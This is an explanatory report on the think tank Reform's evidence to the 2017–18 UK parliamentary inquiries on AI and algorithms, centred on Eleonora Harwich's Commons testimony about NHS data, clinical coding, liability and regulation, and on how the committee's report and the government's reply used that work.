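# Evidence from the think tank Reform to UK parliamentary inquiries on AI and algorithms

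## Reform and the two inquiries of 2017

Reform, a London think tank that researches British public services, renamed itself Re:State in May 2025. It has no connection with the political party Reform UK. In 2017, two select committees of the UK Parliament opened inquiries related to its work. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers (members of the House of Lords) that investigates a subject, takes evidence and reports with recommendations. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Lords committee) studied the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (the Commons committee) studied the use of algorithms in decision-making. Both reported in spring 2018.

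Reform played a much larger part in the Commons inquiry than in the Lords inquiry. Eleonora Harwich, a member of its staff, answered the Commons committee's questions in person, and the committee also quoted a Reform paper on AI in the National Health Service (NHS). The Lords committee's list of witnesses includes neither Reform nor Harwich.

### The think tank

Nick Herbert, later a Conservative MP, and Andrew Haldenby founded Reform in 2001, according to the Wikipedia article *Re:State*. It is both a company and a charity. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Governance REFORM RESEARCH TRUST*, lists 13 May 2004 as the registration date. Re:State's *Financial Statements* (2024) give its charitable object as educating the public through research on public policy, including public services and "the structure and size of national and local government".

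The trust is funded by corporate sponsorship (mostly of events), individual donations and some competitive grants. In 2024 it took in £503,984 and spent £608,339. The trustees blamed the shortfall on that July's general election, which had disrupted sponsored events, so the budget evidently depends a good deal on them. The 2017 accounts may have looked different. In November 2022 the transparency project Who Funds You? gave the think tank a B, the grade for organisations that name at least 85% of the donors who give them more than £5,000. According to the Wikipedia article, the trust also "rigidly retains editorial control" over what it writes, a phrase that reads like the trust's own.

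Reform has a standing interest in value for money. In the 2024 report, its trustees described a "laser focus" on better outcomes and long-term value for money, and recorded that the Treasury had named the think tank an evaluation partner for its new Office for Value for Money. A Re:State paper on disability benefits, as summarised on the website Smart Thinking, criticises the system on behalf of both the people it supports and "those who fund it". Reform had already looked at automation in terms of value for money before either committee asked for views. *Work in Progress*, its February 2017 report on the public-sector workforce, estimated that websites and chatbots could take over almost 250,000 public-sector jobs within about fifteen years.

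Markson (2025), in *Ex-cab sec and politicians share ideas to reform the state*, dates the think tank's change of name to 19 May 2025. It changed its name because the Brexit Party had renamed itself Reform UK, a move the think tank opposed in November 2020 and the Electoral Commission approved the following January. Members of the public then wrote to the think tank offering to stand for election or asking what had happened to their donations. The parliamentary papers of 2017 and 2018 predate this confusion, and "Reform" in them means the think tank.

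### How a select committee takes evidence

An inquiry opens with a call for evidence, a published set of questions with a deadline. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) had eleven questions, from whether the current excitement about AI was warranted to what role the government should take in its development. Anyone could respond, as an individual or for an organisation, and nobody had to answer every question. The committee asked for practical examples and numbered paragraphs. It set a limit of six sides of A4 on the first page of the call but required a one-page summary with longer submissions on the last page, so the limit was probably flexible.

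A submission becomes the committee's property, but it counts as evidence only once the committee accepts it. The committee gives each accepted submission a reference number, with the prefix AIC in the Lords inquiry and ALG or ADM in the Commons one, and normally publishes the submission on its website. The author may then publish it elsewhere, provided they make clear that it was written for the committee.

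Witnesses give oral evidence by invitation. The committee tells them which topics are likely to come up, then questions them, usually in a public, broadcast session at Westminster. Questions are numbered in one sequence across the whole inquiry, so a footnote in a committee report may read only "Q230".

After the hearings the committee agrees a report, and the government replies to it in writing. The UK government's *AI in the UK* (2018), its reply to the Lords report, came out on 28 June 2018. According to Hansard (2018), the official record of debates, peers debated the report on 19 November. The Lords committee could no longer press the matter by then. The House had created it for this one inquiry, and it ceased to exist when it published its report, according to its page on the UK Parliament website. The Commons committee is permanent and can return to a subject.

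The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's experience with AI suggests that government replies should be treated with caution. *Algorithms in decision-making*, the committee's 2018 report, recounts the history in its introduction. In 2016 the committee recommended a "Council of Data Ethics", and the government agreed to set one up. Later that year the committee repeated the call in a report on robotics and AI. The government answered in 2017 that the Royal Society and the British Academy were working on the question, but the committee judged that the two academies' report did not address algorithms more generally. Ministers did not announce the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body on data and AI with £9 million in funding, until November 2017.

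### Origins and timetable

The Commons inquiry began with a suggestion from outside Parliament. The committee had invited the public to propose subjects and received more than 70 ideas. Nine people then pitched theirs to the MPs in person, in a session that PublicTechnology's *MPs to investigate the use of algorithms in decision-making* compares to the television programme *Dragons' Den*. Stephanie Mathisen, a policy officer at the campaign organisation Sense about Science, argued that algorithms had replaced human judgement in many decisions "quite rapidly, and with little debate". Mathisen wanted the government to be open about where it used them, and wanted Parliament and the public to be able to check them for bias. The MPs took up three of the pitches, and began with this one. (The others concerned hydrogen fuel cells and the time limit on research with human embryos.)

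The inquiry opened in February 2017 under Stephen Metcalfe as chair, and stopped when the prime minister called a general election. After the election, the new committee, chaired by Norman Lamb, decided to continue it. The report therefore has two lists of written evidence, one from each Parliament. Several bodies, including the Royal Society and the Information Commissioner's Office, appear in both lists, so the 78 submissions come from fewer than 78 contributors.

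The House of Lords appointed its committee of thirteen members, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, on 29 June 2017 and gave it until 31 March 2018 to report. The members held hearings, visited the AI company DeepMind and Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, and took a lesson in programming a neural network, a type of program that learns from examples through layers of simple connected units.

| | Lords committee | Commons committee |
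|---|---|---|
| Start | 29 June 2017 | February 2017; resumed after the June 2017 election |
| Deadline for written evidence | 6 September 2017 | 21 April 2017 (first call) |
| Written submissions | 223 | 78 (47 before the election, 31 after) |
| Witnesses in person | 57, in 22 sessions | 21, on four days |
| Hearings | October to December 2017 | 14 November 2017 to 23 January 2018 |
| Report | 16 April 2018 | 23 May 2018 |
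| Evidence from Reform | None listed | Oral, 16 January 2018 |

The two committees' hearings overlapped, and both heard from Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute. The Lords reported first, and the Commons committee wrote that it had taken their conclusions into account where relevant, so arguments that persuaded the peers could also influence the MPs.

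### What Reform gave to each

Reform gave only oral evidence to the Commons inquiry. UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018), the web edition of the committee's report, lists Harwich, Reform's Head of Digital and Tech Innovation, as one of a panel of four on health on 16 January 2018. Reform is in neither of the report's two lists of written evidence.

The Lords position comes from the second appendix to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018), which lists everyone who gave evidence. One asterisk marks a witness who only spoke, two asterisks a witness who spoke and also wrote, and a name without an asterisk belongs to someone who only wrote. Under R the list runs from Professor Chris Reed straight to Research Councils UK. Under H it goes from Dr Hugh Harvey to HM Government. Reform thus gave the Lords committee no evidence of either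 kind, at least none that the committee accepted. (An author whose submission the committee had turned down would not be in the appendix, though nothing suggests that this happened to Reform.)

Reform's absence is a little surprising, because the Lords report has a chapter on healthcare and a section on how government adopts and buys AI, both close to Reform's interests. Other policy organisations, such as the Center for Data Innovation and the RSA, submitted evidence. Timing may partly explain the absence, since Reform published its NHS paper, *Thinking on its own*, in January 2018, four months after the Lords deadline and a month after the last Lords hearing.

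Reform wrote the NHS paper for general publication, and the Commons committee quoted the published version, so the paper is not evidence in Parliament's sense of the word. In its footnotes, the committee cites Harwich's testimony by question number and the paper by title, month and page. In the same paragraph as the NHS paper, it cites another think tank, Polygeia, by the reference ALG0043, because Polygeia had sent in a submission. The Lords appendix covers only evidence, so Reform's absence from it does not show whether the peers cited its publications.

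### What a citation shows

A citation is good evidence that someone on the committee or its staff had the work and found a passage worth using, but much weaker evidence that the committee agreed with it. For example, the Lords committee wrote that many witnesses were interested in universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, and supported trials of it. The committee cited seven written submissions in a footnote, but concluded that it was "not yet convinced" that such schemes were the answer.

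A committee that recommends what a witness proposed may have been persuaded by someone else, or its members may have held the view already. Mathisen's case is unusual because the Commons committee itself credits the pitch with making the case for the inquiry. Most claims of influence lack such a statement, and they often come from the organisation that wants the credit. Re:State, for instance, lists citations of its AI work by two Commons committees among its achievements for 2024, and writes that its proposals "were reflected" in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The citations are easy to check, but checking the second claim requires comparing the plan with Re:State's proposals and with what others were proposing at the time.

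Organisations can also influence a committee without being cited in its report. The chairman of the Lords committee met Microsoft's director of technology policy informally, and the members had a private briefing from the National Cyber Security Centre. Reform has informal channels too, chiefly its events, and the Wikipedia article *Re:State* lists Norman Lamb, the Commons committee's chair, among past speakers. Such contact is ordinary in Westminster and proves nothing about the report on algorithms, but a count of citations could miss some of Reform's influence as easily as it could exaggerate it.

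## Testimony to the Commons committee, 16 January 2018

Harwich shared the Commons committee's panel on healthcare with three other witnesses. Dominic King was clinical lead at DeepMind Health, part of Google's AI company DeepMind. Ian Hudson ran the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. Harry Hemingway, a professor at University College London, came from the Farr Institute, a research centre for health data. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2018), runs from Q208 to Q293.

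Harwich spoke during 16 of those 86 questions, sometimes saying only a word or two. Norman Lamb, who chaired the session, had asked the witnesses to answer only if they had something to add, and many questions concerned DeepMind's dealings with hospitals, so King did most of the talking. Harwich mentioned Reform's new NHS paper at the start, but none of Harwich's answers covered its proposals for sharing profits from patient data.

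### Older and newer algorithms

Lamb began by asking how the NHS used algorithms and where the biggest gains might lie (Q209). Harwich first distinguished expert systems, which follow rules written by people, for example to flag a hospital patient whose condition is getting worse, from machine-learning systems, which find their own patterns in past cases. The NHS had used expert systems, the older type, more widely. Most of the benefits Harwich listed were future possibilities: earlier detection of disease, help for people to look after their own health, and automatic scheduling of operations. One promising field was image recognition, which might find breast cancer in mammograms.

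Harwich gave a Danish example of a newer system already in use. According to an article Harwich had read, a virtual assistant in Denmark listens to emergency calls, classifies them more accurately than people do, and sends help when it detects a heart attack. The transcript's footnote here cites *The other side of the coin*, but that paper is about the harm done by not using health data, which fits a later answer of Harwich's much better. The footnote is probably misplaced, which leaves the Danish claim without a source.

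King was more cautious, saying he "would struggle to identify one example" of AI like DeepMind's that was in use at scale and had robust clinical evidence. His answer is compatible with Harwich's, which was mostly about potential, but it suggests that the mammogram example was not yet proven and in wide use. DeepMind was studying mammograms with Imperial College London, and King expected its research projects to need a couple of years of clinical studies even if the algorithms worked.

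DeepMind's Streams, which the Royal Free hospital trust in London used to alert staff to sudden kidney damage, did not use AI. King told the MPs that it ran the NHS's existing rules-based algorithm (Q254), so in Harwich's terms it was an older system with a modern interface. Nurses reported saving up to two hours a day, but King had no published evaluation to show the committee.

In 2018 King could not name a proven innovation, but the difficulty has since shifted from proof to adoption. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Broken NHS innovation system losing opportunities to ease NHS pressure* (2026) reports that AI and personalised medicine too often fail to get from pilots to use across the NHS, and refers to "proven innovations" that the service struggles to adopt.

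### Clinical codes and the older records

Neil O'Brien asked what more the NHS and the rest of government could do with their data to help the AI industry (Q229). Harwich answered that the quality of the data mattered as well as the spread of new tools, because an algorithm that learned from poor data might entrench health inequalities. Lamb asked whether the quality needed work (Q230), and Harwich pointed to clinical codes, the short labels doctors use to record diagnoses and treatments. Trusts and GPs had categorised diseases differently depending on their IT supplier, which made their data hard to link. A standard system was about to replace the old codes. The committee later quoted this answer in its report.

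Type 2 diabetes, for example, has different codes in the two main GP record systems. *Spatial distribution of clinical computer systems in primary care in England* (Kontopantelis, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) reports that 56% of 7,526 general practices used EMIS in August 2016 and 34% used SystmOne. Both systems used Read codes, a vocabulary the NHS adopted in 1985, but the web page *Read Codes* describes two versions of it. EMIS practices used version 2, though the company was preparing to move them off it, according to Digital Health News' *The long Read* (2015). SystmOne practices used version 3, or CTV3, according to *SNOMED CT update for SystmOne practices* (2018). The version 2 code for type 2 diabetes is C10F, which the study *Algorithms for the Capture and Adjudication of Prevalent and Incident Diabetes* used. The CTV3 code is X40J5, as listed in OpenCodelists' *Type 2 Diabetes*.

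If one patient with diabetes is registered at an EMIS practice and another at a SystmOne practice, a search of the two practices' pooled records for C10F will find only the first. A machine-learning system trained on those records, with C10F as the sign of diabetes, will then learn from an example that wrongly labels the second patient as not having the disease. The same problem can arise when one patient moves house and changes from one kind of practice to the other, because the records from before and after the move will use different codes for the disease.

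Such errors would vary by region. Kontopantelis and colleagues found that 77% of practices in the NHS's East region used SystmOne and none in Lancashire did, so a search for the EMIS code alone could badly undercount diabetes in the East while getting the count about right in Lancashire. This partly supports Harwich's worry about unequal results, but the inequality here would follow geography more than poverty, because practices on the different systems were in areas with similar levels of deprivation.

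Pairing C10F with X40J5 solves the problem for one disease, but a table for all of medicine is much harder to make. *Phenotypes and rates of cancer-relevant symptoms and tests* puts the number of codes at about 88,000 in Version 2 and 140,000 in CTV3, so some 50,000 CTV3 codes cannot have a unique match. The study began with the NHS's published conversion files, but these missed some relevant codes and occasionally matched unrelated ones. It therefore also had to search for codes by name, and two clinicians checked the results. *A Harmonised Approach to Curating Research-Ready Datasets*, which combined GP data from England, Wales and Scotland, also found the differences in coding a major challenge.

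Lamb went further than Harwich and suggested that inconsistent coding must make the historical data "of limited value, to some degree" (Q231). Harwich had only begun to answer when Lamb turned to Hemingway, who called the older data "a treasure trove". Hemingway said that there were ways around the coding problem and that researchers repeatedly found the data better than they expected (Q232). This was compatible with Harwich's evidence, which was only that the data were difficult to link, and the later research supports both witnesses. In the diabetes study, 95% of the people newly given the C10F code had other evidence of the disease in their records, such as medication or blood tests. The codes were reliable, at least for this disease, and the difficulty was in translating them.

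King's experience suggests that common codes would have removed only part of the work. DeepMind spent many months cleaning and labelling data from Moorfields Eye Hospital before its research could start (Q234). It needed scans with every pixel labelled, and the NHS had none. King wanted large, representative datasets that any qualified group could use, which Lamb called "a pretty massive undertaking".

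The standard system that Harwich mentioned but did not name was SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms. PRIMIS's *SNOMED CT NHS Digital implementation update* describes a plan to start in general practice in April 2018 and cover the whole health system by April 2020. The wider roll-out to SystmOne practices did not start until April 2020. The changeover in Wales was still incomplete when *Creating a Research-Ready Data Asset version of primary care data for Wales* was published in December 2025.

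A shared vocabulary does not by itself let hospitals see each other's records. King described having a premature son who went through four London hospitals, none of which could see the others' notes (Q242). The government is still trying to create a single patient record for everyone in England, through the Health Bill, according to PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026).

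### People missing from the data

Several of Harwich's other answers were about people who do not appear in health data, or appear only when they are ill. Asked what else might help, Harwich suggested using data from trackers, sensors and wearable devices, but acknowledged that someone might already be doing so (Q233). A watch can show what pulse is normal for its owner because it can record continuously, including when the owner is well, while a GP's record holds a reading from the day of an appointment.

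Lamb later pointed out that only some people own such devices, and that an algorithm trained on their data might suit them best (Q260). King replied that DeepMind needed data from many places and populations, but he did not address wearables. Hemingway gave a precedent from heart disease, where algorithms that leave out social factors disadvantage the people at highest risk (Q261).

Harwich made a similar point when answering the session's last question, which was about GP at Hand, an online GP service from the company Babylon (Q293). Harwich had not studied the service closely but had noticed a disclaimer that strongly advised people with chronic conditions not to use it. Harwich doubted that the service was the most important improvement to public health if its users were mostly healthy people who liked to track their vital signs. That doubt also applies to Harwich's own suggestion about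 wearables. Hemingway wanted a rigorous evaluation of the service, and added that several GPs hoped such tools would leave them more time for empathy and judgement.

Harwich also argued that patients who opt out of data sharing may harm others, because their absence can "skew samples" and distort the picture of the population's health (Q249). To take an invented example, suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease. If everybody shares their data, researchers see a rate of 10%. If half of the sick people opt out and everyone else stays in, researchers see 50 cases among 950 people, or about 5%, and anyone who plans services from that figure will provide for about half the need. If the same number opt out at random, the rate stays close to 10%. The distortion therefore depends on who opts out as well as how many do, and Harwich had no figures on either.

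Hemingway argued for sharing more dramatically, repeating an unnamed person's comparison of the people who die because the NHS does not share data to a planeload falling out of the sky every day (Q247). Hemingway also accepted that re-identification, in which someone works out whose supposedly anonymous record they are reading, could cause real harm. The MPs had a recent reason for caution, because the Royal Free had given DeepMind 1.6 million identifiable patient records without asking the patients. King accepted a share of the blame for failing to inform them properly (Q218 to Q219). Harwich proposed public education and "a renewed social contract" about data, admitting that the phrase might sound clichéd, and did not propose ending the right to opt out.

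### Winning trust

Harwich also thought that distributed ledgers could help to detect tampering with data and let people see who had used their data and for what purpose (Q249). A distributed ledger is a record that several parties hold copies of, so they can detect a change to one copy by comparing it with the others. Harwich thought that programmers could write data protection law into a "smart contract", a program on the ledger that applies its terms automatically, but warned that ledgers were not a complete solution to incompatible systems. King described a related DeepMind project, the verifiable data audit, which was to give hospitals and eventually patients cryptographic proof of how the company used their data (Q245).

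A ledger suits rules that a program can easily enforce, such as one that lets a certain researcher open a certain file until June. It is less suited to rules that require judging whether a hospital has told its patients enough about what it is doing, which was the failing at the Royal Free that King raised most often.

Bill Grant asked whether a lack of trust was holding algorithms back (Q262). Harwich said that besides protecting privacy and proving to doctors that the tools were useful, designers should think about the interface, and an algorithm should show "something of a rationale" for its decision. That would help with "buy-in". King agreed that no clinician wants a black box that "spits out" a diagnosis nobody can question, but listed clinical evidence as a separate demand (Q263). Clinical evidence is needed separately because an explanation can make a doctor more willing to accept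 a diagnosis without making it more accurate, and a convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis is worse than no explanation.

Harwich's answer on test results has a similar weakness. Carol Monaghan asked whether the public should see the results of algorithm tests (Q286), and Hemingway replied "yes, yes, and more", with patients involved from the start. Harwich added that the abstract of a scientific paper would be of little use to most patients, so somebody had to work out how to present the results in a way that was "effective in reassuring patients" (Q288). That aim is sensible only if the results are good, since bad results ought not to reassure patients. King offered a partial safeguard, which was that DeepMind published its study plans in advance so that outsiders could later ask about any study whose results never appeared.

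On ethics boards, Harwich held up DeepMind's arrangements as an example for other companies, and King helped clarify what they were (Q279). DeepMind had a research unit, Ethics & Society, which King called "effectively a think-tank", and a separate team of independent reviewers. Harwich did not point to any decision that either group had changed. She agreed that hospitals' own ethics boards should take part in decisions about algorithms (Q280), and King said the boards would need training first, as they had when keyhole surgery was new.

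### Liability, testing and regulators

Vicky Ford asked whether algorithms needed an audit or a certificate, and who should be responsible when one failed (Q270). Harwich answered only in a written note to the transcript. Harwich wrote that the real subject was legal liability, and that AI should follow the same procedures as "other medical" (presumably devices), with a clear means of recall and clear liability. Harwich ended the note by asking the MPs what influence insurance companies would have on who is liable. Harwich did not say why insurers matter, but a hospital is unlikely to use an algorithm that its insurer will not cover, so insurers could set rules that Parliament had never discussed.

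Harwich's note describes a system similar to the one Hudson described for algorithms that stay the same after release. If the algorithm counts as a medical device, its developer must test it, weigh its risks and benefits, plan how to monitor it and obtain a CE mark, the sign that a product meets European requirements. The developer is then responsible for its accuracy, as long as people use it as instructed. Many developers certified their own products at the time, but new rules were about to bring in outside reviewers.

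Algorithms that keep learning in use are harder to certify (Q276). The certificate describes the program on the day of the review, and the version that harmed a patient may have changed before anyone can recall it. Hudson said that nobody had yet worked out the best way to regulate them. King expected doctors to keep the final decision, with the algorithm as one input among many, but said that DeepMind should be "absolutely liable" for failures in making its algorithms work and monitoring them. Developers can pass liability on by contract to the organisations that use their systems, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that they had far too much freedom to do so.

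Hemingway wanted algorithms to face a tougher test than medical devices did. Medical journals already contained thousands of algorithms for predicting disease, but few were valid, fewer were in use and fewer still benefited patients (Q221). Every publication on AI in healthcare that Hemingway had read was positive, which "probably, is not the truth" (Q276). Hemingway therefore proposed randomised trials for some algorithms, as for drugs. Researchers would randomly choose which patients' care involved the algorithm, then compare the patients' outcomes. When Lamb asked whether algorithms should be tested as rigorously as drugs, Hemingway called that "a good starting point" (Q277). Hudson preferred rules proportionate to the risk, and did not think an algorithm necessarily needed the same testing programme as a new gene therapy (Q278).

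Harwich's note, with its comparison to other medical products, does not settle this disagreement. A device certificate shows that an algorithm does what its developer claims, such as finding tumours in scans. Only a comparison of patients' outcomes can show whether finding those tumours helps anyone, and King had been unable to point to such a comparison at the start of the session.

Monaghan also asked whether regulation should be general or specific to each sector (Q283). Harwich opposed a "general, mega-big algorithm regulator". Harwich said broad principles, such as support for human flourishing, could apply everywhere, but the rules should differ by sector and build on existing bodies. In support, Hudson pointed out that even within a single sector, the MHRA's rules already had to cover some 500,000 devices, from walking sticks to implantable defibrillators. Separate regulators may,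 however, leave some harms uncovered. In 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many bodies helped regulate AI but none co-ordinated them, so some people would be harmed and get no redress. A co-ordinating body need not be the single large regulator that Harwich opposed, but Harwich did not discuss who should co-ordinate the regulators.

Health policy on AI has remained sector-specific. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) set out a framework for medical AI, and the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). In November 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee still wanted more powers for the MHRA and clearer rules on using general-purpose language models in healthcare. Those models are hard to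 fit into Harwich's approach because the same product can answer a patient's medical question and draft a letter to a bank.

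## How the Commons report used Reform's work, and what followed

The second chapter of the Commons committee's report, which UK Parliament published on 23 May 2018, cites Reform in five footnotes, four to the NHS paper and one to Harwich's testimony.

| Paragraph | What the committee took from Reform | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The health system relies heavily on paper files, and most of its IT does not use open standards | NHS paper, p. 6 |
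| 14 | Without digitisation, the NHS will adopt little machine learning | NHS paper, p. 6 |
| 16 | People hesitate to share data because they do not always understand what happens to it | NHS paper, p. 3 |
| 17 | A standard system will replace the NHS's inconsistent clinical codes | Harwich's testimony, Q230 |
| 28 | The government should set national conditions for earning money from patient data, and look at sharing profit and risk | NHS paper, pp. 39–40 |

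Only paragraph 28 contains a proposal. In the other paragraphs, the committee used Reform as a source on the state of the NHS. Three of the four references to the paper are to its first six pages.

The committee knew about the paper by its January hearing. Lamb spoke of AI's "immense opportunities" to transform health in *NHS needs to pursue AI, says think-tank*, a Pulse news story about the paper's publication, and he began the hearing by mentioning that Harwich had just produced a report.

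### What Reform argued in the paper

Reform's *Thinking on its own* presents AI as a way to carry out the NHS's existing plan, the Five Year Forward View, which aimed to narrow gaps in people's health, the quality of care and funding. Reform thought AI could help with all three, for instance by predicting who was likely to fall ill, reading mammograms thirty times faster than people can, and taking over paperwork. But it advised the NHS to introduce AI gradually and not to base the service's aims on the technology, which it called "an enabler not the vision".

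Most of the sixteen recommendations concern obstacles. Several would have given the MHRA the added tasks of deciding what trials an algorithm needs before release, inspecting its training data, and testing both the algorithm and the data for bias. Another would have made technology companies answer for failures in the same way as makers of medical devices and drugs, which explains the unfinished phrase about "other medical" products in Harwich's note to the transcript.

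The two citations in paragraph 14 rest on Reform's argument that machine learning improves through a "virtuous circle", in which a hospital uses an algorithm, records what happens, and feeds the result back so that the algorithm can learn from it. For example, if an algorithm predicts that a patient is about to deteriorate and a nurse records the outcome on paper, that outcome is never fed back, and the algorithm cannot learn whether the prediction was right.

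Replacing paper records is not enough if the new systems are incompatible. Open standards are published formats that any supplier can build into its software, so one company's system can read another's files. All general practices already had electronic records, but hospital trusts used a range of systems that stored information differently. Reform therefore wanted the NHS to generate all new data in machine-readable form, and suppliers to make their systems compatible from the start.

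Other evidence to the committee supported this picture. King told the MPs that an NHS hospital probably still had paper prescriptions, doctors with pagers and referrals arriving by fax (Q210). The committee added that the NHS was behind its own timetable. In 2015 a national board had expected records to be fully digital by 2020, but a review the next year gave 2023 as a more realistic date. The committee also cited a technology firm's calculation that 43% of NHS trusts were investing in some form of AI. That is compatible with Reform's prediction of "sparse" adoption, because a trust can pay for a trial without putting anything into general use.

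Reform also wanted to oblige NHS bodies to submit data to the data quality maturity index, a quarterly publication on the quality of NHS data. NHS Digital (2018), which ran the index, replied on 12 January. Its director of data, Daniel Ray, agreed that "we need to get the data right", but he wrote of encouraging partners to use the index, whereas Reform wanted to make submission compulsory.

### Understanding and trust

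In paragraph 16, the committee set out the case for sharing health data, then cited Reform's explanation that people hold back because they "do not always understand what happens to their data". According to Reform, only 41% of people trusted their GP surgery to use their data appropriately, and 35% trusted the wider NHS.

Lack of understanding and lack of trust need different remedies. An explanation helps a patient who does not know what happens to their data, but a patient who learns from it that a hospital has passed identifiable records to a company may trust the hospital less. Reform mostly proposed explanations. It suggested a chatbot to guide people through the rules on NHS data, and wanted every organisation that deployed AI in the NHS to state on its website what the tool was for, what data it used and how it protected anonymity.

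The committee's next example suggests this would not have been enough. Care.data, a scheme for sharing patients' data, ended in 2016 because too few patients and doctors accepted it. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health system on confidentiality, responded by requiring stricter consent agreements and opt-outs, so patients gained some control as well as information.

### Two mistakes in paragraph 17

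The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote that Harwich thought the move to standard clinical codes would be "a positive step forward". The footnote cites Q230, but those words do not appear there or anywhere else in the committee's transcript. Harwich told Lamb that "things are being done" and then described the new system. The rest of the quotation is accurate, and the added words are fair to Harwich's meaning, so a drafter may have put a paraphrase in quotation marks. The transcript is still the better source for quoting Harwich.

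The paragraph contains a more serious mistake about King's evidence. The committee wrote that DeepMind took many months to prepare NHS data before it could start on an algorithm to diagnose kidney disease. King had been describing the eye scans from Moorfields (Q234), and Streams, DeepMind's kidney tool, did not learn from data. The committee also blamed a "lack of digital NHS data" for slow progress, whereas the data in King's example existed but needed cleaning and labelling.

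This confusion affects the argument about money. In paragraph 28 the committee refers back to paragraph 17 when it describes the records the Royal Free gave DeepMind, so a reader who follows the reference will conclude that the company used 1.6 million people's records to develop an AI product. King had told the MPs twice that Streams was for patients' direct care, not AI research (Q219 and Q222). He had an obvious interest in making the distinction, but the committee did not dispute it.

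### The Royal Free deal and the value of patient data

The Royal Free and DeepMind signed their agreement in 2015. According to King, doctors at the hospital had approached the company about acute kidney injury. He said the condition killed about 40,000 people a year in England and that a quarter of cases were preventable. The hospital received no money for access to the records.

Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told the committee that the NHS had fallen for "the magic of the algorithm company" without realising that its own dataset was the important part. Shah argued that more companies would offer algorithms, but the public sector had a monopoly on the data. He said it should therefore avoid exclusive contracts and ask its partners to be more open.

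The committee placed Reform's proposal directly after Shah's remarks. Reform wanted the health department and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to write a national framework of conditions for generating commercial value from patient data "in a way that is beneficial to the NHS". NHS Digital would then help hospital trusts and local planning partnerships apply the framework to their own deals. Reform also suggested the government explore agreements to share profit and risk.

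Suppose a hospital can either sell access to its scans for £1 million or accept 5% of the profits from any product the company builds with them. A hospital that chose the share would get £5 million if the product made a profit of £100 million, and nothing if it failed. A national framework could help hospitals judge such offers, because a hospital may negotiate only one such deal, with a company that has negotiated many.

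Hemingway found the discussion of commercial value "somewhat premature", since nobody yet knew whether the products worked (Q227). Profit sharing partly avoids this problem, because the two sides need not agree in advance on what the data are worth. But they must agree on how much of the eventual profit comes from the data, which is difficult when a company uses the same software in many fields. King said that DeepMind's algorithms were general and also used outside healthcare, and that this had implications for sharing intellectual property (Q224). With its existing partners, the company had talked more about sharing revenue.

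DeepMind's agreement with Moorfields shows that a hospital can also receive benefits other than money. Moorfields kept the labelled scans and could share them with other researchers. It would also get any resulting product free, either for a set number of years or permanently (Q223). King offered only to think about how to share revenue if there ever was any. A national framework might have turned that offer into a definite term of the agreement.

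The Moorfields project fits Reform's proposal better than the Royal Free deal does. If DeepMind did not use the Royal Free's records to develop an algorithm, there may have been little profit from the data to share. A framework could still have made the hospital ask what it was getting in return for access and whether the company needed so many records. The Information Commissioner's Office found fault with the use of patients' data to test the software and the failure to tell patients enough about it. A framework would not have fixed either problem, and a hospital that earns money from its records has to explain that to its patients as well.

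### What the committee recommended

In paragraph 31 the committee asked the Crown Commercial Service, which arranges contracts for public bodies, to commission a review from the Alan Turing Institute or other experts. The review would set out a procurement model for algorithms developed with private companies, one that "fully realises the value for the public sector". The committee also wanted the government to explore data trusts as a forum for making these deals. It called both steps urgent because public bodies were already signing agreements without comprehensive national guidance.

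Reform and the committee both wanted national terms in place of improvised local ones. Reform proposed a framework for patient data under the health department, while the committee proposed a model for the whole public sector under a purchasing body. A procurement model suits deals in which the government buys an algorithm, but it suits the Royal Free's deal less well because the hospital gave nothing in return that a purchasing department would normally count as payment. The committee's recommendation asked the government to negotiate for better services and transparency. It left out profit sharing, although the committee had quoted Reform on the subject three paragraphs earlier.

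It is hard to tell how much of paragraph 31 came from Reform. Shah had made the commercial argument by Q18, at the start of the inquiry and about two months before Reform published. Reform acknowledged that the Life Sciences Industrial Strategy, a 2017 plan led by the medical scientist John Bell, already promoted a framework for realising the value of NHS data. The idea of data trusts came from the AI review the government commissioned in 2017. At the January hearing, Lamb suggested a framework and Hemingway "strongly" agreed (Q228). Reform's own contribution was to combine these ideas and say which bodies should act on them.

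The same difficulty arises with regulation. In the summary of its full report, the committee asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to review how far each main sector regulator oversaw algorithms, and to guide the regulators in extending that work. Harwich and Hudson had both made similar arguments in January, but the committee credits neither of them in the summary.

### The government's reply

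The government replied on 10 September 2018, according to UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications, *Algorithms in decision-making inquiry*. Computer Weekly's *Government positive to Science and Technology Committee's report on algorithms* (2018) called the reply "overwhelmingly positive", but The Register's *MPs' proposal to cash in on public-private algos given a solid 'maybe'* (2018) called it "mealy-mouthed". According to Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'*, the government appears to have rejected the procurement review.

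The government's wording allows all of these readings. As quoted by Tech Monitor (2018), the government wrote that the Crown Commercial Service regularly reviewed the need for new commercial agreements and would "explore the points raised by the Committee" with the Alan Turing Institute and others. It added that data trusts "may offer one mechanism" to support such arrangements. The government expressed interest but did not agree to commission the review, which was close to a refusal because the request was marked urgent.

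It was also unclear what a data trust would be. A government official had told the committee that data trusts would protect privacy, give interested parties a voice and share the value of the data fairly. The AI review had defined a data trust as "not a legal entity or institution" but a set of relationships built on repeatable terms. Jack Hardinges of the Open Data Institute thought this version was meant to save organisations from negotiating each agreement from scratch. If so, a data trust would be closer to a standard contract, and so to Reform's national framework, than to the forum the committee had in mind.

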